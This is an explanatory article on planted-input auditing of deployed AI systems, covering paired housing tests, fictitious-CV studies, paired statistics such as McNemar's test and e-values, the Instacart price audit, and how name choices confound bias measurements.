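# Testing deployed AI systems with planted inputs

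## What planted-input testing is and where it comes from

Planted-input testing is a way of examining a deployed AI system from the outside. An auditor invents an input (such as a job application, a user account, or a web page containing an unusual phrase), places it among other people's inputs, and infers from the output how the system treats inputs of that kind. The method suits people who cannot look inside the system, which is nearly everyone except the company that runs it.

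Early in 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tried this on Manatal and Talenteria, two recruitment platforms that use AI to score applicants (*Humanless Resources?*, 2026). The testers posted ten identical adverts for a technologist and created ten candidates with the same CV. In the first round, each candidate applied to a different advert; then all ten applied to the first advert. The testers did the same for a legal officer's job, and they repeated the first round with a CV that ChatGPT had written from the wording of the job description.

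On both platforms, identical CVs received different scores. On Talenteria, the gaps were wide enough to separate an interview from a rejection. The ChatGPT CVs scored higher than the human-written ones, even though they named no employers or universities. Talenteria (2026) replied that scores may vary somewhat, and that qualified human reviewers also sometimes weigh the same CV differently. Human reviewers do differ, but a recruiter who sees a score beside a name has little reason to suspect that a second run would have produced a different one.

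Each of those CVs was a planted input, meaning one that an auditor makes and sends into a live system, knowing its contents and, where possible, the right response. The pipeline is everything between input and outcome, including data collection, filters, hidden instructions, one or more models, rules applied after the models, and human reviewers. The operator is the company or agency that runs the pipeline, though in recruitment a software vendor and an employer often share that role. An auditor who can only send inputs and see outputs has black-box access.

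### The stages of a pipeline

How much an auditor can learn from black-box access depends on where they can access the system. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a reference design for a CV screener built on a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT. The design is easiest to understand by following one CV through it.

At intake, the software collects the application and turns it into text for the model. The applicant sees the form but not this text, so they can't tell if the parser has dropped the second column of their CV. Some software also adds information the applicant didn't send. Manatal advertises "candidate enrichment", which includes scraping public social media data to build profiles. For an invented candidate, the software may find no such data or may find a namesake's, and an auditor posing as an applicant can't tell which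 the model received.

The software then adds the organisation's job requirements, screening rules, and permissions for making exceptions. An applicant sees only the public advert. An employer sees more, which matters when interpreting the results in Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026). The testers had signed up for free trials as an employer, so they wrote the job listings themselves and saw scores that applicants do not see. Even with this access, they found little or no explanation of how either platform turned a CV into a score.

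Next the model evaluates the CV. Depending on the design, it may return a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, or a comparison with other candidates. The format affects what an outsider can detect. In an experiment by Roy and colleagues, the model MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's CV an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three desirable ones. When they asked for a yes or no instead, the model shortlisted every version every time, so an auditor who saw only the shortlist would have concluded that the qualifications made no difference.

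Finally, the software stores the result, perhaps with stated reasons, and a recruiter or a further rule acts on it. The applicant gets an invitation, a rejection or no reply, and cannot tell whether a person or an automated threshold produced that outcome. Employers told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that they tend to use automated tools early in recruitment, before any direct human contact, and only for certain kinds of role, so a planted CV may never be processed by the AI.

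A consumer chatbot works similarly but gives faster feedback. The user's message may pass through a filter, then go to a model along with the operator's hidden instructions and perhaps some search results. The model's reply may pass through another filter. The user sees only the message and the reply, and if the reply is a refusal, any of those parts could have caused it.

### Housing testers, fictitious CVs and mystery shoppers

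People tested closed decision processes this way long before software was involved. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, trace housing tests to a community group, the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan. In November 1953 and March 1954, the group sent Black testers to 27 property firms to ask for a particular kind of flat. After each one left, a white tester went in with the same request. The group found discrimination at 22 of the 27 firms.

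The procedure has since become standard. Organisers recruit and train the testers, draw a random sample of advertised homes, and give both members of each pair an income and household that would qualify them equally for the home. The two then contact the agent separately, usually in random order, and each writes up the visit without speaking to the other. The matched pair, meaning two planted inputs that are alike except for the feature under test, comes from this procedure.

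Housing groups used such tests to catch individual landlords, and researchers used them to measure a whole market. In Brooklyn in August 1960, the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights organisation, took up the case of a Black family who had heard that a flat was no longer available. Over the next five days, white callers were told that it was still available, while callers who identified themselves as Black were told that it had gone. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) reports the landmark research study, a national one by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). In spring 1977, about 300 white and 300 Black testers, in matched pairs, shopped for advertised housing in 40 metropolitan areas.

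Paired testing can show that an agent treats two people differently, but not that a rule the agent applies to everyone harms one group more, as the economist Stephen Ross pointed out in the National Academies' *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* (2002). The same limit applies to tests of software. A screening program that marks down every gap in employment would pass a matched-pair test on sex and could still shut out many mothers.

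No two human testers match in every respect, and testers usually know what the researchers are looking for and cost a lot to train and send out. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided all three problems by sending fictitious CVs instead of people. This design is called a correspondence study, and researchers in Britain had already used it on employers by 1970. Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper adverts in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent four per advert, two stronger and two weaker, and within each quality level they randomly chose which CV carried a distinctively African-American name and which a distinctively white one. They drew the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested and dropped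 those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that many respondents did not associate with the expected race.

Applications with white names received a callback, meaning a phone call or e-mail inviting the applicant to interview, 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names. The gap was 3.20 percentage points, a ratio of 1.5, which works out to about ten applications per callback for white names and fifteen for African-American names. Because the names were assigned to CVs at random, they must have caused the gap. Employers called back none of the applicants for 83% of the adverts. The gap came from the 8.4% of adverts where employers favoured white names and the 3.5% where they favoured African-American ones.

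Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged three limits of their design: it measures callbacks rather than job offers or wages, a name only hints at race, and newspaper adverts are only one of several routes to a job. A test of an AI screener shares the first two limits and sometimes makes the first worse, because a score is even further from a job offer than a callback is. But testers can often have the software score the same CV under ten different names, whereas an employer would notice the repetition.

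Planted-input testing also draws on mystery shopping, in which a trained tester poses as an ordinary customer and compares what happens with what the company promised or the rules require. This comparison needs no second tester, so a single visit can reveal a breach. Pinkerton, the security company, dates the term to the 1940s in *Demystifying Mystery Shopping* (2014) and says the original purpose was to find dishonest employees. By the end of the century, British companies were commissioning mystery shopping to measure service quality, a use that *The role of mystery shopping in the measurement of service performance* (1998) investigated. Financial regulators now use it too. CGAP, a financial-inclusion group based at the World Bank, recommends that they use it to spot misconduct that deserves a closer look, but warns that it does not measure the experience of customers across a whole population.

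### From landlords to platforms

In May 2014, Sandvig, Hamilton and two colleagues proposed using audit studies to test websites. *Auditing Algorithms* argued that search engines, video sites and online marketplaces had become the places where discrimination might happen, and that the audit study was the obvious tool for finding it. The paper credited HUD with inventing the audit study in the 1970s, but the method was about two decades older. It described five designs, which differ in whether the researcher puts anything into the system.

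| Design | What the researcher does | Plants inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm, if the operator discloses it | No |
| User survey | Asks real users what they saw, or collects their searches and results | No |
| Scraping audit | Sends repeated requests and records what comes back | Not in the sense used here |
| Test-account audit | Runs programs that pose as users with chosen profiles | Yes |
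| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to act as testers | Yes, if they follow a script |

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading the code, seemingly the most direct of these methods, would settle much, because large systems are too complicated to interpret by reading and their behaviour depends on the data that flows through them. They gave the example of Reddit, a discussion site that had published part of its ranking code. Expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did, and people who wanted to find out ended up feeding it data and watching the result.

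A user survey doesn't disturb the live system, but it cannot establish causes. If poorer users get worse search results, the reason might be their income, their location or what they searched for. Scraping is a borderline case because every request is a kind of input. A journalist at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 micro-genres of film by requesting one Netflix page after another, which amounted to copying a catalogue. He would have been planting inputs if he had changed one detail of a request to see whether the answer changed.

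That leaves test accounts, often called sock puppets, and recruited testers. Both give the researcher the control over what the system receives that made the housing and CV studies persuasive. Sandvig and colleagues preferred recruited people, largely because they thought automated accounts could violate American computer-misuse law. Researchers have still used test accounts, including in housing, where the method began. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues built online profiles associated with particular demographic groups to audit housing sites.

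In their 2014 paper, Sandvig and colleagues wrote that housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered individually, whereas an audit of a search engine is in practice an audit of Google. That description of housing audits fits the HUD studies but not the Brooklyn test of 1960, where the testers wanted to know about one flat and one agent. Tests of AI systems mostly resemble the Brooklyn case, and they face the same difficulty that the target is identifiable and has a reputation and a reason to object.

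### Four questions a planted input can answer

Auditors use planted inputs to find out four rather different things, and a design that suits one of them may be useless for another.

The housing testers and Bertrand and Mullainathan asked whether an outcome depends on a given feature. Answering that question requires matched pairs, and enough of them to rule out chance. Tests of software also need an identical-input control, which means sending the same input at least twice to measure how much the system varies by itself. Privacy International used ten identical CVs for this. On a platform where the same CV can earn both an interview and a rejection, a gap between a single Emily and a single Lakisha doesn't show that the name affected the result.

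To find out where an input travels, an auditor can plant a traceable marker, which is unique content whose later appearance shows that a system collected it or learned from it. For example, an auditor might give a new e-mail address to only one company. If another company then writes to that address, it has travelled beyond the first company. This test doesn't require a pair of inputs or a score, but the auditor must be confident that the marker could not have appeared by coincidence.

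Testing can help check whether a system is what its operator says it is. Google had stated publicly that it would never use hard-coded rules to favour its own services in search results. Sandvig and colleagues recount that Benjamin Edelman ran searches in 2010 and found what looked like such rules, with Google Health always coming first for health-related keywords. The same question now arises about which model a product uses. Talenteria's website advertises an integration with ChatGPT, but Privacy International could not establish whether ChatGPT powers the whole platform or whether Talenteria also uses its own model.

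Auditors can use planted inputs to test whether a deployed AI system will ever do something forbidden. For example, a bank's chatbot must not reveal one customer's balance to another. If an auditor with two test accounts gets the chatbot to reveal one account's balance to the other even once, that shows it can break the rule. A thousand failed attempts don't prove that it never will, and how much they should reassure anyone depends on statistics and on how well the auditor chose the attempts.

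### How a live test differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score a model under conditions they control. Roy and colleagues, for example, used 210 CVs for 14 jobs and ran each CV 20 times on each of four models with openly available weights, for a total of 16,800 evaluations. They wrote the prompts, knew which models they were using, and could remove a single qualification and rerun everything. They did not study text extraction from real CVs, recruiters' behaviour or hiring outcomes. A job applicant therefore cannot learn from their results what happens at a particular company, which may use another model, another prompt and a parser that misreads the file.

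A live test includes all of that, whether or not the auditor knows it is there, which makes the results harder to explain. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, notes that one laboratory evaluation had no measure from live deployment, and that in one observational audit nobody could separate the effects of the vendor, the people, the data and the pipeline. Planting the inputs removes some of that confusion because the auditor knows what went in, but it does not show which part of the system caused a result. Privacy International could show that Talenteria's scores changed when the CV stayed the same, but could not show whether the model, the prompt or the scoring method caused the change.

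## Measuring the effect of one changed feature

A matched pair estimates how much an outcome changes, on average, when one feature of an input changes and the rest of the input stays the same. Take a CV numbered i, and count its outcome as 1 if the candidate advances and 0 if not. Call that outcome Yᵢ(A) when the CV carries feature A, say a man's name, and Yᵢ(B) when it carries feature B, a woman's. For n pairs, the estimate is

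(1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ(A) − Yᵢ(B)]

which is just the share of A versions that advance minus the share of B versions. If the software returns a score instead of a decision, the same formula works with scores.

Housing researchers could only approximate the effect of changing one feature. The National Academies' *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study*, the 2002 report of a workshop on HUD's tests, cites the economist James Heckman's definition of discrimination, which is based on an imagined experiment where race varies and everything else about the person and the circumstances stays constant. Participants pointed out that nobody can assign a person's race the way a doctor assigns a drug or placebo. An auditor can, however, change only the name on a CV. The result still applies only to the kinds of CV and job that the auditor chose.

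### Keeping everything else the same

A system can treat two identical files differently. The operator may update the model between the two submissions. A website may show different things to visitors on different devices or in different cities, and it may be running its own experiment on a random share of its users.

An auditor can deal with these differences by synchronising or by randomising. Synchronising removes the difference by sending both members of a pair at the same moment, from the same place and the same kind of device. Where that isn't possible, the auditor randomises which member goes first or which device each one uses. The difference remains, but it affects A as often as B, so it doesn't bias the average.

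The order of visits matters most when the thing on offer can run out. If an agent lets a flat between two visits, the second tester is told it has gone, whatever their race. In the East Manhattan tests the Black tester always went first, so flats let between visits would have counted against the white tester and made discrimination look rarer than it was. With a random order, such cases should cancel out.

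One test can also contaminate the next. In 2012, someone in Boston who searched Google for "hawaii" and then immediately for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters got results about the shop's branches in Hawaii. The effect disappeared if they waited about ten minutes between searches. Auditors therefore wait between queries or start each one in a fresh session.

Paired tests are harder to run on a CV screener that ranks candidates against each other, because the two CVs in a pair compete if they are sent to the same advert. Researchers can avoid this in the laboratory. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) scored every CV separately and compared the scores only afterwards, so a changed decision had to come from a changed score. Someone testing a live pipeline can't require separate scoring. They can send the two CVs to similar adverts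 chosen at random, but then the adverts differ too, so the pair is less closely matched.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor sends 400 pairs of CVs to a screening service and gets these results.

| | B advances | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A advances | 180 | 45 | 225 |
| A does not | 25 | 150 | 175 |
| Total | 205 | 195 | 400 |

The A versions advance 56.25% of the time and the B versions 51.25%, a gap of 5 percentage points. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor starts by assuming that the feature makes no difference (the null hypothesis). In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur compare this assumption to a legal presumption, where whoever disputes it carries the burden of proof.

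The 330 pairs whose members got the same outcome cannot show which version the system prefers. That leaves the 70 discordant pairs, meaning those whose two members got different outcomes. If the feature makes no difference, each of these is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test asks how surprising a split of 45 to 25 would be in 70 tosses. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √70, or 8.37, so

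z = (45 − 25) / √(45 + 25) = 20/√70 = 2.39

and the p-value is about 0.02. In other words, if the feature made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would turn up about one time in fifty.

The other 330 pairs don't affect z, but they do affect the size of the gap. If the auditor had sent 4,000 pairs and found the same 45 and 25, z would still be 2.39, but the gap would be half a percentage point. An audit should therefore report the gap and its margin of error as well as the p-value. Here the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 9.1 points, so the effect could be trivial or large.

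If the auditor ignores which CVs were paired and compares 225 out of 400 with 205 out of 400 as two unrelated groups, the gap is still 5 points. But z falls to about 1.42 and p rises to about 0.16, which most readers would treat as no finding.

Pairing helps because CVs and jobs differ far more than the two versions of one CV do. A strong candidate for an easy job advances under either name, and a weak one fails under either name. In an unpaired comparison all that variation counts as noise. In a paired one it cancels, as the formula for the variance of a difference shows:

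Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

In the example, the first two terms add up to about 0.496 and the last subtracts 0.323, leaving 0.173. So an unpaired audit would need nearly three times as many CVs to be equally precise. If the two outcomes in a pair were independent, the covariance would be zero and pairing would not improve precision.

The number of pairs needed is hard to plan because it depends on what share will be discordant, which the auditor doesn't know beforehand. *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* (Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson, 2016) gives sample sizes for McNemar's test for this reason. With a true gap of 5 points and 17.5% of pairs discordant, as in the example, a standard calculation gives about 550 pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result. With 400 pairs, the chance is about two in three, so a second auditor could repeat the test perfectly and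 find no significant gap without contradicting the first.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the test on a much larger scale. It gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name, and asked for a yes or no on each candidate. This was a laboratory test, since the researchers queried the models directly with their own prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, returned a yes for only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Every model released in 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one favouring Black-named candidates, up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

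Gao and colleagues used each job posting in four pairs, but McNemar's test assumes that pairs are independent. A posting with an odd requirement could skew all four pairs in the same direction, and the test would count them as four separate pieces of evidence. They therefore redid the calculation by resampling whole postings instead of single pairs, and their main conclusions held. The correction could make a large difference in an audit of one employer with few vacancies.

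### Separating the feature from the system's own variation

In the worked example, the 25 pairs favouring B may reflect a preference for B in certain jobs, or the system's answers may be unstable and would have differed on those CVs even if the inputs had been identical. An identical-input control can distinguish between these explanations.

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. Operators can turn off most of that randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, as Gao and colleagues did, treating each decision as deterministic. Some variation can remain because servers process several users' requests together in batches, and a different batch can change the rounding in the model's arithmetic enough to change its choice between two almost equally likely words. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for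 Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether this affects when models refuse a request. In tests of three small models, 0.51% of the safety-related results at first seemed to change with the batch.

A manual check of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were real. The other 46 were mistakes by the automatic scorer, which had, for instance, counted a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, which is small compared with the swings Privacy International saw on Talenteria. An auditor who sorts outcomes automatically should also read the discordant pairs by hand, ideally without knowing which member is A, because scoring errors also show up as discordant pairs.

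Random variation produces discordant pairs equally in both directions. Suppose a particular CV advances with probability p each time it goes through the system. The chance that the first copy advances and the second doesn't is p(1 − p), the same as the chance of the reverse. Noise therefore adds pairs to both sides of McNemar's comparison, which makes a real gap harder to detect but doesn't create one on average.

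Suppose the auditor also sends every A version a second time, and 48 of these 400 identical pairs disagree, about 24 in each direction. The 25 pairs favouring B are roughly what noise alone would produce, and the 45 favouring A are well above it. If only 8 identical pairs had disagreed, noise would explain about 4 of the 25. The other 21 or so would be candidates whom feature B really helped, and opposite preferences for different jobs would be partly cancelling out in the 5-point average.

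HUD faced the same ambiguity with human testers. In two metropolitan areas it sent three testers to each advert, two of them of the same race. *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* calls the comparison between those two a direct measure of random differences in treatment. Most housing studies had no third tester and relied on subtraction. The gross measure is the share of tests that favour the white tester (11.25% in the example, with A in that role), and the net measure subtracts the share that favour the minority tester, leaving 5%. This counts every test favouring the minority tester as a random difference, so the result is too small if agents systematically steer white homeseekers away from particular units, as *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* notes. HUD's 2012 study still gave the net measure more weight, because experience suggested that the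 gross measure included many random differences.

Repeating each input and averaging the results reduces the noise, but with diminishing returns. If σ² is the variance of a single run around that input's own average, τ² is the variance of the true effect from one pair to another, and the auditor runs each member k times, then

variance of the estimated gap = (τ² + 2σ²/k) / n

Only the second term shrinks as k grows. If 12% of identical pairs disagree, as in the first version of the control, the worked example has 2σ² = 0.12 and τ² = 0.0525. These values give these margins of error.

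| Pairs | Runs of each CV | Submissions | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 800 | ±4.1 points |
| 400 | 2 | 1,600 | ±3.3 points |
| 400 | 5 | 4,000 | ±2.7 points |
| 400 | 20 | 16,000 | ±2.4 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 4,000 | ±1.8 points |

For a fixed number of submissions, new pairs are always better than repeats, as the last row shows. Repeats are worthwhile when pairs are expensive to make or the number of adverts is limited. If creating a pair costs c times as much as one submission, the best number of runs is about (σ/τ) × √c, which is four when σ = τ and c = 16. Every audit needs to run at least some inputs twice, because noise can't be measured from a single run. Auditors should also spread repeats over the whole audit, to catch changes over time and because a system that stores and reuses its first answer will look perfectly stable.

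Benchmark data suggests that averaging can be worthwhile. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation between runs was usually larger than variation due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference. Pairing and averaging together reduced that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

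### Testing many features and stopping early

When there is no real effect, a p-value below 0.05 should still turn up by chance one time in twenty, so an auditor who runs enough tests will get a false positive. With 14 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, which gave them a threshold of 0.0036. Two gaps that had been significant at 0.05 no longer were, those for Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041).

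The result in the worked example would also not be significant if the auditor had tested four features and reported the most striking one, because the corrected threshold would be 0.05/4 = 0.0125 and the p-value was 0.017. This correction makes real effects harder to detect, so it helps to name one main comparison before sending any inputs and to label the rest as exploratory.

Checking results as they come in causes a less obvious version of the same problem. Live tests cost money and may attract attention, so an auditor would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But the p-value fluctuates as data arrives, and an auditor who checks it after every pair and stops the first time it falls below 0.05 is in effect running a new test each time. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that an auditor who keeps checking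 for long enough is certain to reject the null hypothesis even when it is true.

Their solution uses e-values, which are easiest to understand as the winnings from a bet. The auditor starts with £1 and, before each discordant pair arrives, bets 30% of the current sum that the pair will favour A. A win multiplies the money by 1.3 and a loss by 0.7. If the feature makes no difference, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the auditor can't expect to profit, whatever rule they use for when to stop. A large sum is therefore evidence that the feature makes a difference.

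An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running version for which this holds whenever the auditor stops. By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the auditor's initial £1 ever grows to £1/α is at most α. For a 5% error rate, the auditor can therefore stop and declare a finding as soon as £1 has become £20. They can check the results after every pair, extend or abandon the test, and change the stake, as long as they set each stake before seeing the result it applies to.

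This freedom can delay a finding. In the worked example, 45 wins and 25 losses turn £1 into 1.3⁴⁵ × 0.7²⁵, or about £18. Unless the money had passed £20 earlier, the auditor would have no finding yet, although McNemar's test on the same 70 pairs gives p = 0.02. But the auditor could send more CVs, and one more pair favouring A would raise the total to £23. An auditor who had planned 400 pairs for McNemar's test and got p = 0.06 could not simply send more.

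The bet above pays out only if the system favours A. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how AI models read financial charts, covers both directions by running a second bet the opposite way. That doubles the error rate, so each bet must reach £40 to keep the overall rate at 5%. According to the same paper, shuffling related results doesn't make them independent. If four pairs share a job posting, the auditor should bet on the posting as a whole.

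A sequential test saves more queries when the effect is larger. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used a betting test to detect services that secretly send 30% of requests to a different model. The test needed about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different-sized model from the same family, and about 68 for another distinct model. When only the temperature setting differed, it almost never reached a verdict within 200 queries. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) found a similar pattern with another kind of sequential test. On one dataset, the test compared how often two groups received a favourable decision, and reached the right answer every time after about 200 queries. When it compared only people whose true outcome was positive, it used more than 2,400 queries on average and was right 20% to 30% of the time, counting inconclusive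 runs as wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell below a set standard for any sizeable group of cases, a broader question than whether two versions of a CV get different results. They let the auditor choose each new case based on earlier ones. In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases, while auditors who followed a fixed plan often missed it and passed the system.

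### The Instacart price audit

An identical-input comparison can be a control or the whole audit. In September 2025 Groundwork Collaborative, an American economic think tank, used one to find out whether the grocery delivery platform Instacart was showing different people different prices for the same food. It worked with the American consumer group Consumer Reports and the American news organisation More Perfect Union, and published the results that December as *Same Cart, Different Price*. Instacart had bought Eversight, which made AI software for testing prices, in 2022.

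The researchers ran one test at each of five shops, three branches of Safeway and two of Target. In four of the tests, volunteers joined a video call and followed instructions to put the same 18 to 20 items into their Instacart baskets at the same time. They took screenshots of the prices and left without buying anything. They chose to collect from the shop or, for Target, gave the shop's own address, so that delivery costs wouldn't affect the comparison. Of the 437 people who took part, many sent incomplete screenshots or picked the wrong product size or branch. That left 193 usable submissions, 179 from the online tests and 14 from the fifth test, which was held in person.

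Of the items tested, 74% appeared at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Totals for the same basket varied by about 7% on average. In Seattle, some shoppers saw a total of $114.34, and others saw $119.85 or $123.93.

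Shoppers fell into a few distinct groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. At the Target in Saint Paul, nearly all shoppers belonged to one of seven groups. Prices that changed during the call could have produced some of these differences, but they would not easily explain this pattern. Random glitches would have given shoppers many different totals.

Location could also have explained the price differences, since the online volunteers were spread across the country. To test this, the researchers gathered people in a conference room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington and had them shop at that store on their own phones and other devices. The results looked the same as in the online tests. The 14 usable submissions are too few to measure anything precisely, but they show that distance could not be the whole cause, because people sitting together with different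 devices and accounts still saw different prices.

The gap between the highest and lowest price tends to grow as more shoppers check it, because each one is another chance to find an extreme price, so "up to 23%" doesn't describe what a typical customer overpaid. Groundwork Collaborative also estimated that the 7% variation could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a family spends on groceries, and a family would pay that much extra only if it were charged prices at the high end every time.

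Each volunteer signed up for a single session, so the researchers could not see whether the same person would get the high prices again the following week. They looked for differences by age, race, gender, income and how often people used Instacart, and found none that were statistically significant.

This null result is weak. In the published totals for the Target in North Canton, Ohio, the standard deviation is roughly 2.5% of the average basket. If the other shops were similar, a comparison between two equal halves of the 193 shoppers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1%, or $174 a year for the family above. To have the same chance when comparing a group of 20 people with everyone else, the difference would have to be about 1.7%. Correcting for the number of traits tested would raise both figures. The volunteers were also comfortable with technology and did not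 represent the population. The researchers had no shopping histories from the Safeway tests. To find out whether a customer's history affects the price, an auditor would have to assign histories to test accounts at random.

In a reply printed by Groundwork Collaborative, Instacart said that it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. It said that only ten retail partners ran such tests and that most customers saw the standard price, but added that food brands advertising on the platform might use behavioural data to decide on discounts. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart, which then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge. The volunteers could not have learned from their screenshots who was setting the price.

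*Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a set of slides for a United Nations working group, contrasts Instacart's claims with its patents, which mention purchase history, age, gender and income. Instacart explained that patents use broad language to keep options open, and a patent does show only what a company might do. In response to the company's claim about the standard price, the slides report that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. That figure comes from the Seattle test alone, and it doesn't contradict the claim. In that test, 62% of shoppers saw a box of Wheat Thins crackers at $4.89, which was the highest of its four prices and may well have been the standard one.

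Instacart confirmed the central finding. On 22 December 2025, in *Ending Item Price Tests on Instacart*, it acknowledged that the tests had shown people different prices for the same item at the same shop, and ended them immediately. It repeated that the tests had never relied on personal data or shopping behaviour. The Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reported that the company had offered the service to retailers since 2023 and would not say how many customers it had affected.

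Instacart now promises that two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same shop will see the same prices. Anyone can check this with two phones. But Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* noted that retailers and brands may still test promotions and discounts on different customers, so a repeat audit would have to record the original and discounted prices separately. The September volunteers' screenshots captured both. In Washington, a bottle of ketchup cost everyone $4.99, but it was shown as marked down from $5.29 for some shoppers and from as much as $5.59 for others.

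## Making test inputs that stand for real cases

An auditor can measure a gap precisely, with a narrow confidence interval, and still not know what the system was responding to. Bertrand and Mullainathan wanted to measure the effect of race, but they changed names, which also hint at a person's class, age and nationality. Whether a test measures what its designer intends is a question of construct validity, and sending more pairs doesn't answer it.

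Some features are easy to change in a test input. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) gives the example of software that must reject applicants without a PhD. There are only a few levels of education, so an auditor can edit that line of the CV and try them all. Gender is harder to change because many parts of a CV can suggest it, such as a first name, pronouns, a women's college or a netball captaincy. If the auditor changes only the name, the other clues remain, and the software may respond to them and ignore the name.

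Cyberey and colleagues avoided this problem by working inside the models. They found the pattern of internal activity associated with a trait such as gender, removed explicit markers of the trait from the text, and then pushed the activity one way or the other while the model made decisions in simulated court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The decisions often depended substantially on the trait, even where ordinary word edits had found little or no bias. An outside auditor can't repeat that experiment, and changing a model's internal activity isn't the same as giving it a CV that somebody might send. But the results are a good reason not to treat a null result from one pair of names as evidence that a model has no gender bias.

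### What else changes with a name

Suppose a screening program gives the same CV these average scores under four kinds of name.

| | Name suggests higher class | Name suggests lower class |
|---|---|---|
| White name | 70 | 66 |
| Black name | 69 | 65 |

An auditor who compared the top left with the bottom right would report a race gap of 5 points, but race accounts for only 1 of those points and class for the other 4.

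Using several names per group protects against one odd name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and put each name on every application. This let them leave out each name in turn and check whether the result depended on it. But averaging across names doesn't help if all five names in a group suggest the same class, and Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate class from race.

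The auditor has to pretest the names. Bertrand and Mullainathan's pretest in Chicago identified racially ambiguous names but not class differences. In a fuller pretest, the auditor would also ask respondents how old and how well educated the person sounds, and keep only names that match on those answers. When the decision-maker is a language model, its associations with the names matter more than those of people in Chicago. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how well their models picked up the racial signal in each name, so a small gap could mean that a model treats the groups alike or that it missed the signal. An auditor with direct access to the same model could ask it, in a separate session, what each name suggests.

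It also helps to signal the trait in more than one way, such as by name in some pairs and by membership of a professional association in others. Each signal also suggests other traits, but if two very different signals produce similar gaps, the trait they share is the most likely cause.

Changing a name can also change the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read. A rare name may take up three tokens where a common one takes up one. A placebo edit, a change that should make no difference, can show whether this affects the results. Suppose swapping a common white name for a rare white name lowers the shortlisting rate by 2 percentage points, and swapping it for an equally rare Black name lowers it by 2.5. Most of the apparent race effect is then due to the name's rarity. An identical-input control would not reveal this, because every copy has the same name.

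Vohra and Ravikiran ran two kinds of placebo test. In one, the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. In the other, all the candidates had names from the same race and gender, and the researchers sorted them into made-up groups, so any gap between the groups had to be a false positive.

Even so, the researchers nearly reported an artefact. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the applications, the Black–white contrast appeared to reverse, by 0.32 of a point. But in that subset, Black and white names were attached to different applications, whose ratings averaged 2.96 and 3.39 before any rewording. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01. Matched pairs are meant to prevent this error, but the researchers reintroduced it by taking a subsample.

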